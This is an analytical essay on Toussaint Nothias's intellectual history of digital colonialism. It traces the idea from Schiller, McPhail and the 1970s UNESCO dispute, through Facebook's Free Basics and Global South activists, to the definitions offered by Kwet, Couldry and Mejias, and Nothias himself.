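# Toussaint Nothias's intellectual history of digital colonialism

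## Nothias's article and the ideas it draws together

Digital colonialism is the domination of societies through digital technology, described as a form or continuation of colonialism. Critics who use the phrase are usually referring to the power of a few very large companies, most of them American, over people in the Global South, the poorer and mostly formerly colonised countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. They disagree about exactly what the phrase means and how literally to take the word "colonialism". Related terms include data colonialism, tech colonialism and algorithmic colonization.

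In *An intellectual history of digital colonialism*, published in the *Journal of Communication*, the communication scholar Toussaint Nothias (2025) asks where the charge of digital colonialism came from. He mostly examines who made it before it became common in universities, and why scholars in several fields took it up at about the same time. He also offers his own definition of the term.

Interest in digital colonialism has surged recently. For *Colonialismo digital* (2026), Manuel García Domínguez and Lucía Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo searched ten databases for the phrase "digital colonialism" in English and Spanish. They found 1,175 records, removed duplicates and works that touched on the subject only in passing, and kept 51 studies, including Nothias's. Their search went back to 2001, but all 51 studies date from 2015 or later, and the numbers climb after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.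 Researchers at institutions in the Global North led 36 of them. General books show the same trend. The Ideas Letter's *Digital Bandung* lists five books on technology published since 2022 with "empire" or "empires" in the title. It also reports more than 2,000 citations for a 2018 article on data colonialism by the media scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias.

### From Free Basics to a history of ideas

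Nothias came to the subject through Free Basics, a Facebook package of selected online services that mobile users could open without paying for data. He began studying it in 2018, when he joined Stanford University's Digital Civil Society Lab as a postdoctoral researcher. Facebook's list of countries where it offered the service was unreliable, so for *Access granted* (2020) Nothias used a virtual private network, software that makes a computer appear to be in another country, to load the Free Basics website from nearly every country in Africa. The landing page showed whether the service was live in each country and which phone company carried it. In July 2019 he found it live in 28 African countries. Facebook's page listed 30, leaving out Botswana, where the service worked, and including Congo, Morocco and Chad, where it no longer did.

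In that paper he defined digital colonialism in one sentence, as the idea that technology corporations today "play a role similar to colonial powers". He wrote that tracing the concept's history was beyond the paper's remit. In an endnote he listed possible precursors, from a dispute at UNESCO in the 1970s to recent work on humanitarian technology, but did not explain how any of them had led to the present critique. The 2025 article sets out to trace that history.

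Nothias became the lab's research director, a role that put him in regular contact with campaigners. According to *DCSL Research Director to Join NYU Faculty* (2023), a notice from Stanford PACS, which houses the lab, he developed research programmes that emphasised collaboration between academics and civil society. The notice also lists a report on "decolonizing data" among the lab's publications in those years. In autumn 2023 he moved to New York University, where he teaches on technology, journalism and civil society. He has continued to work on Free Basics. *Toussaint Nothias*, a profile from Stanford's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences (CASBS), describes a book in progress in which he argues that the project was central to making Facebook the gateway to the internet for much of the world.

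Nothias presented a version of the history at the University of Leeds in May 2022. The talk's abstract, the University of Leeds' *Digital (de)-colonialism* (2022), describes a growing movement of scholars and civil society groups who want to "decolonize" technology, which roughly means ridding its design, ownership and regulation of patterns of power that they trace to colonial rule. Nothias said he would place this movement within the longer history of decolonialism and examine what its demands imply for research, design, regulation and advocacy. He also said he would clarify the conceptual promises and limits of the calls to decolonize, including their blind spots and possible self-contradictions. That August, the author's note to Nothias (2022), *The visual features of Facebook's "free" access*, a blog post for the London School of Economics, still described the paper as a history of a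 global movement at the crossroads of academia and civil society.

Nothias's 2025 article starts from the scholars, where earlier work had started from the movement. In the abstract, he begins by observing that people in communication, law, computer science, anthropology and sociology have all turned to digital colonialism or something close to it. He then argues that the current critique has significant historical precedents, and that digital rights activists from the Global South, who campaign on issues such as internet access, privacy and the power of technology companies, have been developing and popularising the ideas over the past decade. Together, he argues, these two facts help explain why scholars in separate disciplines arrived at adjacent frameworks at the same time, and why now. Finally, he proposes a typology of digital colonialism with six core features, which range from concentrated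 power to a rhetoric of benevolence.

The explanation is the most ambitious part of the article, which would otherwise be a list of forerunners and a definition. In it, Nothias makes a causal claim about how academic ideas form, and he draws the general lesson that communities outside the university play an instrumental role in producing knowledge. The blind spots and contradictions that he promised to examine at Leeds are absent from the 2025 abstract. He does not say whether the charge of colonialism is fair.

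### Five theories behind one word

Writers on technology draw on several theories of colonialism and often slide from one to another. The theories overlap a good deal, but critics who use them look for different things. For example, in the Institute of Network Cultures' *Digital Tribulations 6* (2026), the Brazilian scholar Deivison Faustino, co-author of a book on digital colonialism, objects to the tax exemptions that his government has given Northern companies for building data centres in Brazil. What a critic finds wrong with these exemptions, if anything, depends on which theory they start from.

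Colonialism in the ordinary sense is rule over someone else's country. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of how online platforms prioritise colonial content, defines it as an expansionist project in which one political power dominates another land and its peoples, by settlement, military strength and economic control, in order to expropriate resources. In Portuguese Brazil, for example, enslaved people grew sugar for export. A critic using this definition looks for seizure, so at the data centre she would ask who held the land and the water before the company came, whether they agreed to give them up, and who could force them to. She would have trouble finding settlers or soldiers, which is one reason the literal use of the word is contested.

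Neocolonialism is outside control over a country that is formally independent. Kwame Nkrumah, Ghana's first president, made the word famous in the 1960s. A standard example is the CFA franc, whose rules required former French colonies in Africa to keep part of their foreign reserves with the French Treasury for decades after independence. Much of the technology literature in fact uses this concept. *Data Enrichment Work and AI Labor in Latin America and the Caribbean* (2025) calls digital colonialism a form of neocolonialism that operates through control of digital ecosystems, and *In Consideration of Indigenous Data Sovereignty* (2023) presents digital colonialism and data colonialism as two ways of discussing neocolonialism. A critic using this concept reads contracts to find out what the Brazilian state conceded, under what pressure, and which Brazilians gained from arranging the deal.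 The last question has a precedent in the work of Frantz Fanon, the Martinique-born psychiatrist who joined Algeria's war of independence. He wrote about national elites who, as Faustino summarises him, seek only to be intermediaries for colonial or neocolonial interests.

Dependency theory, which Latin American economists and sociologists did much to develop after the Second World War, holds that poor countries stay poor because of the terms of trade and production that tie them to rich ones. Faustino reasons this way when he says that Brazil exports iron, gold, cobalt, lithium and data, and imports mobile phones. The supplier of raw material gets little, while the profit and know-how accumulate where the finished product is made. He thinks digital services have made these terms worse. Volkswagen and Fiat had to build factories in Brazil, whereas Microsoft can rent out space in its cloud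 without hiring people there or sharing its data-processing technology. A critic who reasons this way therefore looks at jobs, where profits go, and whether local competitors can survive. The criticism need not involve race or conquest, and it would apply equally to a company from a country that never had colonies.

Coloniality refers to patterns of power, knowledge and racial hierarchy that outlast formal colonial rule. García Domínguez and Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo take their definition from the philosopher Nelson Maldonado-Torres, who stresses how these patterns still shape culture, work and the production of knowledge. Their review cites Nothias's article for the point that in 2024 Siri, Alexa and Google's assistant supported none of Africa's roughly two thousand languages. *Decolonial AI* (2020) locates coloniality in systems, institutions and values that persist from the past unquestioned.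 A critic of this school therefore examines defaults, such as whose language, face and land are treated as normal and whose as expendable. Coloniality in this sense does not require foreign ownership. Faustino speaks of a data centre drying up the water of a quilombola community, one of the Black rural communities whose founders escaped slavery. A wholly Brazilian company could also be at fault if planners chose the site because they had always treated such communities as being in the way.

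Postcolonial thought is the study of how colonial rule shaped, and still shapes, culture, knowledge and identity. Its scholars examine novels, maps, news reports and school curricula. Fanon's account of radio in Algeria is an early example. In the 1950s the French used broadcasts to portray the independence struggle as barbaric, and many Algerians shunned the radio as a colonial instrument until militants began making their own programmes. Faustino finds a present-day parallel in image searches for "Amazon", which in his experience return a forest with no people in it, although Indigenous cultivation helped to make that forest. Critics in this tradition also study the language of technology companies. In NYU's *Digital Power Dynamics*, Nothias points to the "discourse of benevolence" among technology leaders as part of a colonial legacy. At the data centre, such a critic would start with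 the publicity and the premise that Brazil "cannot fall behind", which Faustino hears in the country's plans for artificial intelligence. The critic would ask whom Brazil might fall behind and who set the course.

The theories also imply different remedies. If Brazilians owned the building and Brazilian engineers worked in it, that would largely answer the dependency theorist's complaint but might do nothing about coloniality. This complicates the history of "digital colonialism", because two authors who use the phrase may have inherited different arguments. Nothias's own references are mixed. His 2020 endnote includes both postcolonial computing and the 1970s dispute over media imperialism, which was much more about who owned the world's news and communication systems. The title of his Leeds talk uses the vocabulary of decolonial writers, for whom coloniality is the central idea.

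### What a history of ideas can establish

An intellectual historian uses texts, citations, correspondence, conference programmes and interviews to try to find out who said what, when, and under whose influence. Dates are the easiest part to check and to overturn. García Domínguez and Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo report that Nothias, like Couldry and Mejias, traces the first uses of "digital colonialism" to a 2013 book by Roberto Casati, but point to academic uses from 2000 and 2002.

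Influence is much harder to establish. Suppose activists spoke of digital colonialism in 2016 and law professors in 2019. The professors may have learned it from the activists, but both groups may equally have watched the same companies expand and made the same obvious comparison without reading each other. Telling these possibilities apart requires traces of contact, such as a citation, a shared workshop, or a scholar who used to be a campaigner. In the abstract, Nothias says that precedents and activism "help explain" the convergence of the disciplines, which leaves room for other causes. In the NYU profile, he goes further and says that activists in many ways "inspired" the current scholarship, which chronology alone is not enough to show.

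There is still good reason to look for activists. Academic databases hold mostly academic work, and García Domínguez and Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo deliberately left out "grey literature", the reports and other documents that appear outside scholarly publishing. That rule is sensible for a review of scholarship, but using it to find out who had an idea first would credit academics by default. Nothias's years at the Stanford lab let him see what such a search misses. But he is also writing about a milieu he worked in, so the documentary evidence deserves more weight than his general impression of who inspired whom.

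Critics of digital colonialism can use the idea's history to see which assumptions they have inherited. For instance, if part of the present argument descends from governments' complaints in the 1970s, it may reflect a trust in governments that Nothias did not find among African digital rights groups, many of which were fighting state censorship and internet shutdowns. Even a complete history would not settle whether technology companies are colonial, because an idea can misdescribe Facebook despite its long history, or be right even though campaigners spread it for tactical reasons.

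Judging the accusation of digital colonialism requires evidence about the companies, whoever first made it. Nothias has gathered some in his other work, including his test of where Free Basics was live. His blog post for the London School of Economics also relays a *Wall Street Journal* report, based on Facebook's internal documents, that technical faults had led phone companies to charge people for the supposedly free service, costing users about $7.8 million a month over a period beginning in July 2020. The typology needs similar evidence. Nothias draws its six features from what critics have written, but someone must still check how many are present in each company and country.

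## Nothias's case that the idea has older roots and was spread by activists

### Satellites, newswires and imported television

People made similar complaints well before the internet. In *Mass Communications and American Empire* (1969), the American media scholar Herbert Schiller argued that broadcasting, satellites and advertising were extending US power over newly independent former European colonies. The US government defended the "free flow of information" as a universal good, but Schiller thought it favoured whoever already had the most information to send. His reasoning resembles dependency theory, with television in place of manufactured goods. He drew on that theory more openly in *Communication and Cultural Domination* (1976), describing how a country's own ruling groups reshape its institutions to suit a dominating centre.

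Governments took up the complaint in the 1970s. The Non-Aligned Movement, whose members stood outside both Cold War blocs, campaigned at UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, for a New World Information and Communication Order. Its members objected that a few Western agencies supplied most of the world's international news. Latin American governments were prominent in the campaign, and according to The Ideas Letter they also resented the industrial North's control of telephone wires, submarine cables and electrical grids. They wanted a New International Economic Order at the same time. The two demands are connected in dependency theory, because a country that relies on foreigners for its cables and its news is in a weak position to bargain over anything else. Western governments and publishers feared that the plan would license censorship. The United States left UNESCO at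 the end of 1984, partly because of this dispute.

Thomas McPhail, a communication scholar, named the problem in *Electronic Colonialism* (1981). He used the term for the dependence a poor country develops when it imports communication equipment and foreign-made programmes, along with the engineers and technical standards they require. These imports bring foreign norms and expectations, which may slowly change the local culture. McPhail kept the dependency theorists' account of how the relationship works but worried more about its effect on how people think than about its effect on trade balances.

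In his 2020 endnote on the idea's origins, Nothias named the UNESCO debate and post-development theory, a school of the late 1980s that attacked "development" itself as a Western project. He did not mention Schiller or McPhail there. All these precedents resemble the present critique, and the argument about who owns the cables has hardly changed. The main difference is that Schiller, McPhail and the governments at UNESCO mostly objected to what poor countries received, whereas today's critics object at least as much to what companies take out, above all data.

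### Who said "digital colonialism" first

The phrase has a separate and rather confusing history. Nothias reportedly starts with *Contro il colonialismo digitale* (2013), a book by the Italian philosopher Roberto Casati that is largely a defence of reading on paper. Casati was attacking the belief that people should move an activity to a digital medium whenever they can. García Domínguez and Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo point out that he uses colonialism only as a metaphor, without any connection to the history of empire or to relations between rich and poor countries. They found a historical or North–South framework in 92% of the literature they reviewed, and conclude that Casati's influence has been smaller than some authors suggest.

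They propose two earlier scholars instead. Leslie Regan Shade, whom they cite as "Regan", wrote in 2000 about transnational companies with power over a global market and blamed digital colonialism for growing inequality. She drew on a 1999 book by Dan Schiller, Herbert Schiller's son. Melinda Robins, working in McPhail's tradition, asked in a 2002 case study of Senegal whether the internet would transform the country or reproduce existing inequalities. Both are much closer than Casati to what people now mean by the phrase. But neither is among the 51 studies in the review's sample, and Shade's text is older than the search period, so someone may well find an earlier use. Activists have a different candidate, Herbert Schiller's 1976 book, which Rehman (2022) credits with the term in *Platforms Of Oppression*, an article for the Pakistani site Digital Rights Monitor.

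The long quiet period after Shade and Robins matters more to Nothias's argument than who came first. If scholars had simply inherited the idea from them, we would expect a few papers throughout the 2000s. But the review's sample begins only in 2015, the year Facebook faced opposition in India.

### Free Basics

Facebook practiced zero-rating, which lets mobile users reach chosen services without paying for the data, before it described the practice as philanthropy. In 2010 it launched Facebook Zero, a text-only version of its site, through 50 phone companies in 45 countries, and presented it as a business venture. The language changed in August 2013, when Mark Zuckerberg published a paper asking whether connectivity was a human right and announced Internet.org. Nothias treats the two projects as continuous. The Internet.org app, later renamed Free Basics, first appeared in Zambia in July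 2014 with 13 services, including Facebook, Wikipedia, a job portal and a maternal health site.

The phone companies paid for the data. Zuckerberg told them at an industry congress in 2014 that text-only pages would be cheap to give away, and that newcomers who had tried a few services would want to pay for the rest of the internet. His interviewer called it a "gateway drug". Nothias takes up a comparison with the free samples of infant formula that Nestlé gave to mothers in poor countries in the 1970s. Mothers who used the samples produced less milk and then had to buy formula. The comparison fits the marketing better than the harm, because trying Wikipedia on a phone does not make anyone physically dependent on it. Nothias answers that social media companies design their products to be addictive.

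In India, where a billion people were still offline in 2013, a loose group called Save the Internet campaigned against the app for a year. Its members were mostly urban, middle-class developers, journalists and lawyers, and they borrowed hashtags and tactics from American campaigners. They argued mainly from net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. They said that Facebook was choosing which services poor people could see, that it did so without transparency, and that its choices had a Western bias that hurt Indian start-ups. They also complained that the name "Internet.org" implied that the app offered the whole internet and was run by a charity. Facebook changed the name to Free Basics and opened the platform to any service that met its technical requirements. It also prompted Indian users to send the telecoms regulator a ready-written email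 of support. In February 2016 the regulator banned zero-rated services, including Free Basics.

Colonialism was a secondary theme of the campaign. Nitin Pai, a think-tank founder in the coalition, remarked that foreigners "talking down to Indians" would backfire, and the activists appealed to a national pride in technology that the ruling party shared. Marc Andreessen, a Facebook board member, responded to the ban by tweeting that anti-colonialism had been economically catastrophic for India for decades, and asked, "Why stop now?" Nothias writes that the charge of digital colonialism became especially visible after this episode, and that critics have routinely used Free Basics as the perfect example ever since.

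Africa is a harder case for Nothias's argument. At least 32 African countries had Free Basics at some point between 2014 and 2019, and few people protested. Facebook had stopped advertising the project and was working more closely with civil society. It paid for an incubator, run by a South African foundation, that helped 100 organisations put their services on the platform. Many activists also had more urgent worries. The Ugandan entrepreneur Sherifah Tumusiime wrote in 2016 that she had been planning a post on the dangers of Free Basics when her government blocked social media and mobile money on election day. Research ICT Africa, an influential think tank, defended zero-rating where it increased competition. Egypt did ban Free Basics, but reportedly because Facebook would not let the government spy on its users. "Digital rights activists from the Global South" therefore had different concerns,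 and some who knew the product well did not see it as colonial, or at least did not make that their priority.

Nothias told NYU that he spent months checking where the service ran, although Facebook could have told him in minutes. He wants institutions to collect such facts, as they already do for newspaper circulation. His 2022 blog post describes how the free versions affected other people's websites. In 2020 Facebook introduced Discover, which promised access to any site without its data-heavy parts. Researchers in the Philippines found that most sites became arrays of grey boxes. Yahoo was unusable because users had to pay to load the image in its security test, while Facebook's own site kept its features. In Burma, the manager of the only local news site on Free Basics said that other outlets lacked the skills to build a stripped-down version. The technical rules were enough to favour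 Facebook and larger publishers, even if nobody chose which news to suppress.

Some people were also mistakenly charged for access that was meant to be free. Newley Purnell, Justin Scheck and Tom McGinty (2022), in *Facebook Promised Poor Countries Free Internet. People Got Charged Anyway*, reported that many of them found out only when their prepaid credit ran out. Facebook knew for months about the software faults that caused the charges but didn't correct them, and one employee wrote in a memo that the charges breached the company's "transparency principle". The Record later carried a statement that the problem had "largely been addressed".

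The charges grew from about $1.3 million a month to an estimated $7.8 million a month in the year to July 2021. In his NYU interview Nothias puts the year's total at nearly $100 million, which assumes the higher rate for all twelve months. If the charges rose steadily, the total would be nearer $55 million. Facebook's staff had also adjusted the figures for purchasing power, so the actual cash was less. The phone companies received the money, and the estimate covers all of Facebook's free-data products, not just Free Basics. These qualifications don't excuse Facebook, because a few dollars is a month's phone budget for many of these customers.

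Nothias applies his work on zero-rating to generative AI. Technology companies are aggressively giving away AI tools, and they answer anti-monopoly cases by pointing out that their products cost nothing. His earlier work, he says, shows why "we should never conflate free of charge and free". The parallel is only partial, because a free chatbot does not normally cover its users' data costs and a prepaid customer pays for the connection from the start. But companies do have the same commercial reason to arrive first. A Facebook director said in 2017 that the company had wanted "to get out in front of it early" in Africa, and a free AI tool can likewise become the default before competitors or regulators are ready.

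### What the activists wrote

Activists were using the phrase in public soon after the Indian ban. The 2016 re:publica conference in Berlin included an item called "Digital colonialism: a global overview", and a 2017 *Guardian* headline about Free Basics included the words "It's digital colonialism". Both appear on a reading list that accompanies a 2018 interview in Mozilla's Internet Health Report with Renata Avila, a Guatemalan human rights lawyer then at the World Wide Web Foundation. Avila defines digital colonialism as a "quasi-imperial power" exercised through rules, designs, languages and belief systems over vast numbers of people without their explicit consent. She gives the example of Facebook's experimental changes to its news feed in six countries, including Sri Lanka, Bolivia and Guatemala, at the end of 2017. Users were not asked about the changes, and visits to the pages of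 publications and organisations fell immediately.

Avila was less sure what to do about free access. Many Guatemalans had no other way to get information from outside their villages, and she worried that they would be cut off, at least for a while, if "the connected and privileged" campaigned against free services. Still, she thought a truncated internet offered the poor mere subsistence. She proposed antitrust-style regulation and publicly funded AI, and said grassroots movements could not achieve them without governments, cities and cooperatives.

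In an essay for the human rights journal *Sur* in the same year, Avila explained why poorer countries do not simply build their own technology. *Resistance Technologies* (2025) summarises the three obstacles she identified. These countries lack cables, servers and data, and they lose skilled people to emigration. International law exposes them to lawsuits if they favour domestic producers. They also have too little capital to develop products to compete with well-funded foreign ones. A delegate at UNESCO in 1976 would have recognised most of these arguments. This similarity is the best evidence of continuity between the old campaign and the new one, but it does not prove that Avila took her reasoning from the old campaign.

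African writers added other concerns. The Kenyan writer Nanjala Nyabola included a chapter on hate speech and digital colonialism in *Digital Democracy, Analogue Politics* (2018), her book on how the internet has changed Kenyan politics. Neema Iyer, who founded the Ugandan technology group Pollicy, prefers the term "digital extractivism". In an interview with Stanford's institute for artificial intelligence, she lists nine types, including hiring workers where labour laws are weak and moving profits to avoid tax.

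In Pakistan, activists also turned the argument against the state. Rehman accuses American companies of plunder, but she also opposes her government's attempts to make them keep data in the country, because she expects it to use the data for surveillance and censorship. An organiser of Aurat March, a feminist march in Lahore, told her that TikTok removes content by women and queer people to satisfy the authorities. The organiser also described sending platforms detailed spreadsheets documenting false blasphemy accusations against the marchers, only for the companies to ask for timestamps. These activists see the state and the companies as partners, whereas the governments that wanted a new information order in the 1970s had offered themselves as the remedy.

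### Did scholars learn it from activists?

Nothias credits activists with popularising the idea, and the dates support this claim. Activists were using it in public by 2016, before most of the academic literature appeared. His *Boston Review* essay, *How to Fight Digital Colonialism*, also gives the leading role to activists in the Global South, presenting them as guides to "a more just digital future".

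It is harder to show that the activists inspired the scholars, because some academics were reaching the idea on their own. Jandric and Kuzmanic, in *Digital postcolonialism*, were already describing a "new colonial expansion" online in 2015, before India's ban. They started from postcolonial studies of science, which examine how European expansion and modern science shaped each other. Schneider, in *Governable Stacks against Digital Colonialism*, noticed in 2022 that critics "have been converging" on the logic of colonialism. Nothias later noticed the same thing, but Schneider looked to the leaders and theorists of older anticolonial struggles for lessons.

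There is also some evidence of contact between activists and scholars. Nothias says that he builds on the work of digital rights activists and names Nyabola. In November 2022 she gave the keynote, "Decolonising the Internet", at the Association of Internet Researchers' conference in Dublin, where she asked an academic audience whether it was serious about decolonisation. But the articles that made the subject prominent in universities, by Couldry and Mejias and by the scholar Michael Kwet, had appeared in 2018 and 2019, so her keynote could have influenced only later scholarship. Ideas also passed from scholars to activists. Rehman quotes Kwet alongside Avila, and in October 2022 the Indian advocacy group IT for Change interviewed Couldry and Mejias about their theory.

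The main rival explanation is that everyone was reacting to the same events, and Nothias's earlier account leans towards it. In 2020 he wrote that long-standing inequalities between North and South had led "scholars, activists, and journalists" to talk of digital colonialism, without saying which group did so first. He also found that about 62% of English-language news stories on Internet.org and Free Basics from 2013 to 2019 were mainly about India. A professor in London or New York could have followed the affair, including Andreessen's tweet, through newspapers without any contact with campaigners.

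Shared events cannot be the full explanation, however, because they do not determine how people describe them. After Edward Snowden exposed mass surveillance in 2013, critics of Silicon Valley at first talked about brainwashing and behavioural control, according to The Ideas Letter. References to empire became common only later. Somebody had to supply the colonial vocabulary, and activists from formerly colonised countries are obvious candidates, as are postcolonial scholars.

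The 2026 review by García Domínguez and Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo does not settle whether activists inspired the scholars or only popularised the idea, because it left out writing from outside academic publishing. Avila's essay seems to have qualified because she published it in a journal, so one of the best-known activists in this debate is counted as part of the scholarly literature. Better evidence would come from the footnotes of the articles published around 2018 and 2019, and from asking their authors what they had been reading and whom they had met. For now, there is good evidence that activists popularised the idea. They also inspired Nothias, by his own account, but that is unproven for most of the other scholars.

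## What Kwet, Couldry and Mejias, and Nothias mean by the term

The academics who adopted the term "digital colonialism" meant different things by it. Michael Kwet, who wrote his doctoral dissertation on technology in South African schools, thinks the United States is building an empire by owning the systems that everyone else's computing depends on. Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias think companies are seizing human life as a raw material, in rich countries as well as poor ones. Nothias's definition includes much of both ideas. All of them consider Free Basics relevant, so their differences show up mainly in other cases.

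### Kwet: an American empire

In *Digital colonialism*, a 2019 article in *Race & Class*, Kwet argues that the root of the problem is ownership. American multinationals control the software, hardware and network connectivity that make up the architecture of the digital world, and other kinds of domination grow out of that control. The companies gain by charging people rent for things they cannot own and by collecting data through surveillance. In a 2021 essay for the Transnational Institute, also titled *Digital colonialism*, Kwet defined the term more generally as the use of digital technology for the "political, economic and social domination of another nation or territory". This definition does not mention the United States. He argues from evidence that the empire is American, which in principle could change.

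Software is the clearest example of how the control works. A customer with a proprietary licence may run a program but usually may not study or change it. Free and open-source licences permit both, so a government that adopts such software can have its own engineers maintain it. Kwet writes that Microsoft scorned Peru's attempt to switch, and tried to keep African governments from using the free operating system GNU/Linux in ministries and schools. Cloud computing then took away much of what free software had offered, because the program now runs on the company's machines, where users can't study or change it. The company also gets users' data and trains AI systems on it. Better systems attract more users, who bring more data, so it becomes harder for a local competitor to start. Kwet compares this to the colonial trade in which Europe took raw materials and sold back manufactured goods.

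Kwet's most detailed evidence comes from South African schools. When he wrote the essay, Microsoft had contracts with at least five of the nine provincial education departments, and a large staff of trainers taught teachers to use its products. Google was seeking its first provincial contract through a local start-up. The Michael and Susan Dell Foundation offered provinces software that tracks pupils' grades, attendance and "social issues". Microsoft also proposed that the national department collect data "for the lifecycle of the user", from school into adulthood, to study, for example, the link between education and employment. He thinks schools are an ideal place to capture a market because many pupils have no other computer, so whoever supplies the device chooses the software, and future programmers grow up preferring that company's tools.

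Many South Africans wanted these products. Paijens (2026), in *Digital Colonialism; How U.S.' Big Tech interfere in the Colonization of Palestinians*, summarises the 2019 article as saying that officials, NGOs, business leaders and intellectuals helped American firms because they hoped to catch up with the North. Kwet's theory can accommodate this, since empires have usually had local partners, but this demand makes domination harder to distinguish from an ordinary purchase. Kwet has good evidence of dependence but weaker evidence of extraction from schools. The lifetime tracking was only a proposal, and he says only that the education department's own cloud may eventually be used for invasive surveillance. His evidence from policing is stronger. For example, Cape Town and Durban have police vehicles with facial-recognition cameras from Microsoft's network of surveillance suppliers.

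Kwet also counts the American state among the imperialists. *Resistance Technologies* quotes a passage in which he groups the National Security Agency, the US electronic spying agency, with Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft. He rejects the common view that America and China are evenly matched. Using figures from the economist Sean Starrs, he puts the American share of profits in software and IT services at 76%, against 10% for China, and in technology hardware at 63%, against 6%. Most Chinese technology companies dominated only the Chinese market, with exceptions such as Huawei, TikTok and the makers of CCTV cameras. But profit shares show only who earns the money worldwide, and a country that has bought its phone network from Huawei may reasonably worry more about China.

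### Couldry and Mejias: human life as a raw material

Couldry and Mejias chose the term "data colonialism" because, in their view, a new colonialism begins when companies turn aspects of people's lives into data for profit, not simply when something becomes digital. In the abstract of their first article on the subject, Couldry and Mejias (2018) describe data colonialism as combining colonialism's predatory extraction with computing's abstract methods of quantification. They say it operates wherever people or things connect to today's digital infrastructure.

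Couldry and Mejias (2021), in *The decolonial turn in data and technology research*, set out the reasoning most fully. They draw on historians such as Sven Beckert, who have argued that slavery and forced labour were at the core of industrial capitalism, and that the colonies' resources and plantation methods fuelled its growth. On this account, colonial seizure came first and made a new kind of economy possible. Couldry and Mejias think the essential feature of colonialism was that a few people claimed the world's resources for themselves and presented the claim as universal reason, since its methods always varied. Technology companies, they argue, now make the same kind of claim to the data of everyday life. They conclude that a new stage of colonialism has begun, on a par with the original seizure of land, and that it is laying the foundations of a new capitalism. LSE's *Today's colonial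 data grab is deepening global inequalities* (2024) restates the thesis and adds that data colonialism perpetuates the racism and economic inequality left by the old empires.

The geographer Jim Thatcher and his co-authors had already proposed the term "data colonialism" in 2016, but as a metaphor. They built on David Harvey's idea of "accumulation by dispossession", in which capitalists grow richer by taking what others already have. They use the comparison with colonies to help people see what is happening, but their explanation rests on a theory of capitalism and would still hold without the word "colonialism". Couldry and Mejias need the word because they think colonial history explains things that capitalism alone does not, such as why data systems sort people by race and why companies' claims to be developing the world sound so natural. Yet García Domínguez and Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo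 cite the pair's 2019 work as an example of the metaphorical approach. That reading is understandable, since much of the case for a new land grab consists of parallels with the old one. The claim that data extraction will transform capitalism is also partly a forecast, which present evidence can support but not confirm.

Data colonialism can happen anywhere because everyone has a life to record. Komninos, Vonitsanos and Sioutas (2026) apply the idea to ordinary consumers in *From Distorted Mirrors to Sovereign Reflections*, a paper about European digital rights. One of their invented characters, Elena, lets her car insurer monitor her driving through her phone in return for a discount. The app marks her down for braking hard, although she was avoiding potholes and aggressive drivers, and for using a phone that her passenger was holding. Her premium rises, and she cannot take her three years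 of records to a competitor. If Elena, the insurer and the computers were all Greek, Kwet would have no foreign power to accuse, but for Couldry and Mejias this could still be colonialism. They say, however, that the consequences are worst where older colonial inequalities persist.

Couldry and Mejias criticise Kwet for saying little about Chinese companies in Africa, whereas they see China and the West as the two poles of data colonialism. They also think his theory could be redescribed as surveillance capitalism, the business of profiting from data about people's behaviour, in countries that happen to have a colonial past. Here they underrate his argument about ownership. A company that sells schools software they cannot inspect or replace has power over them even if it never looks at a pupil's data.

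### Algorithms and coloniality

In 2020, Abeba Birhane, an Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist, wrote about a related idea in AI research, the "algorithmic colonization" of Africa. She objects to companies that import AI systems as solutions to African social problems with little understanding of the people concerned. She also objects to phrases such as "data mining" and "data-rich continent", which make people sound like a natural resource.

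In *Decolonial AI*, Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac use "algorithmic coloniality" to describe how algorithms reproduce colonial structures of power. One of their examples is Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that tested its tools on elections in Nigeria and Kenya, where data protection was weaker than in Britain. Mohamed worked at Google DeepMind, and he and his colleagues want AI researchers to change how they pursue fairness, accountability and transparency. A technology company could in principle take that advice, but it could hardly take Kwet's, since the sequel to his essay is about digital socialism.

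### Nothias: a system with six features

Nothias defines digital colonialism as a social system in which a handful of actors use digital technology to operate worldwide, with a very unequal concentration of power. They extract profit, data, labour and natural resources, and make sure people depend on their products. They reproduce or accelerate violence, and sometimes create new forms of it. They also impose their own cultural norms and values, all in the name of progress and benevolent help. This summary is based on the Spanish version of his definition given by García Domínguez and Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo.

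Nothias's definition suggests six features of digital colonialism: concentrated power, extraction, dependence, violence, imposed norms and a claim to benevolence. His typology also has six, presumably the same ones. But this list is inferred from his definition, and he may divide the features differently, for instance by separating the exploitation of workers from the extraction of data.

Free Basics fits some of these features much better than others, and it fits benevolence most easily. Mark Zuckerberg compared the service to an emergency number that anyone can dial, and said that connecting the poor might not be profitable "for a very long time, if ever". But Nothias notes that by 2018, Facebook's website on connectivity treated unequal access as an engineering problem. The service continued without the philanthropic language, which suggests that benevolence helps a company introduce such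 a project but isn't needed to keep it going.

Facebook's power was concentrated. It listed 65 countries with Free Basics in July 2019, and it set the technical rules for every website that wanted to join. But it depended on phone companies and governments. Phone companies in Madagascar, Malawi and Tanzania had stopped offering the service by then, and governments could block it.

Nothias gives reasonable evidence of dependence among publishers. In Zambia, Nothias reports, the media scholar Wendy Willems found news sites posting whole articles on Facebook instead of linking to their own pages, because readers would have had to pay for data to follow the links. So the sites gradually moved their online presence to Facebook. Nothias also mentions a 2015 survey in which 65% of Nigerian internet users agreed that Facebook is the internet. This is weaker evidence, since people can believe it without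 ever having used Free Basics. A better test would be what users did in the countries where the service ended. If they bought data and went elsewhere, they were not very dependent.

Facebook at least imposed its own style. The page Kenyan users first saw had Facebook's colours, logo and typeface, and the logos of news organisations appeared within it. The early selection of services leaned towards Western organisations such as the BBC, Voice of America and Deutsche Welle, although the Zambian selection also included a government app and a women's rights group. Only research with users could show whether any of this changed people's values.

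The evidence of extraction is mixed. Activists at Global Voices, an international network of writers and campaigners, pointed out in 2017 that Facebook could collect metadata on everything people did on Free Basics, even if they had not logged in to Facebook. Nothias suggests that the company may have used this data to develop products for phone companies. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the programme helped Facebook to gain about 10 million users a month in the second half of 2021, but we would need Facebook's accounts to know how much those users were worth. Labour and natural resources are harder still to connect to the service. *The Drift* reports that young Kenyans earned $1.50 an hour reviewing Facebook posts for incitement to violence, which one of them called "mental torture". This counts against the company, but it would be true even without Free Basics.

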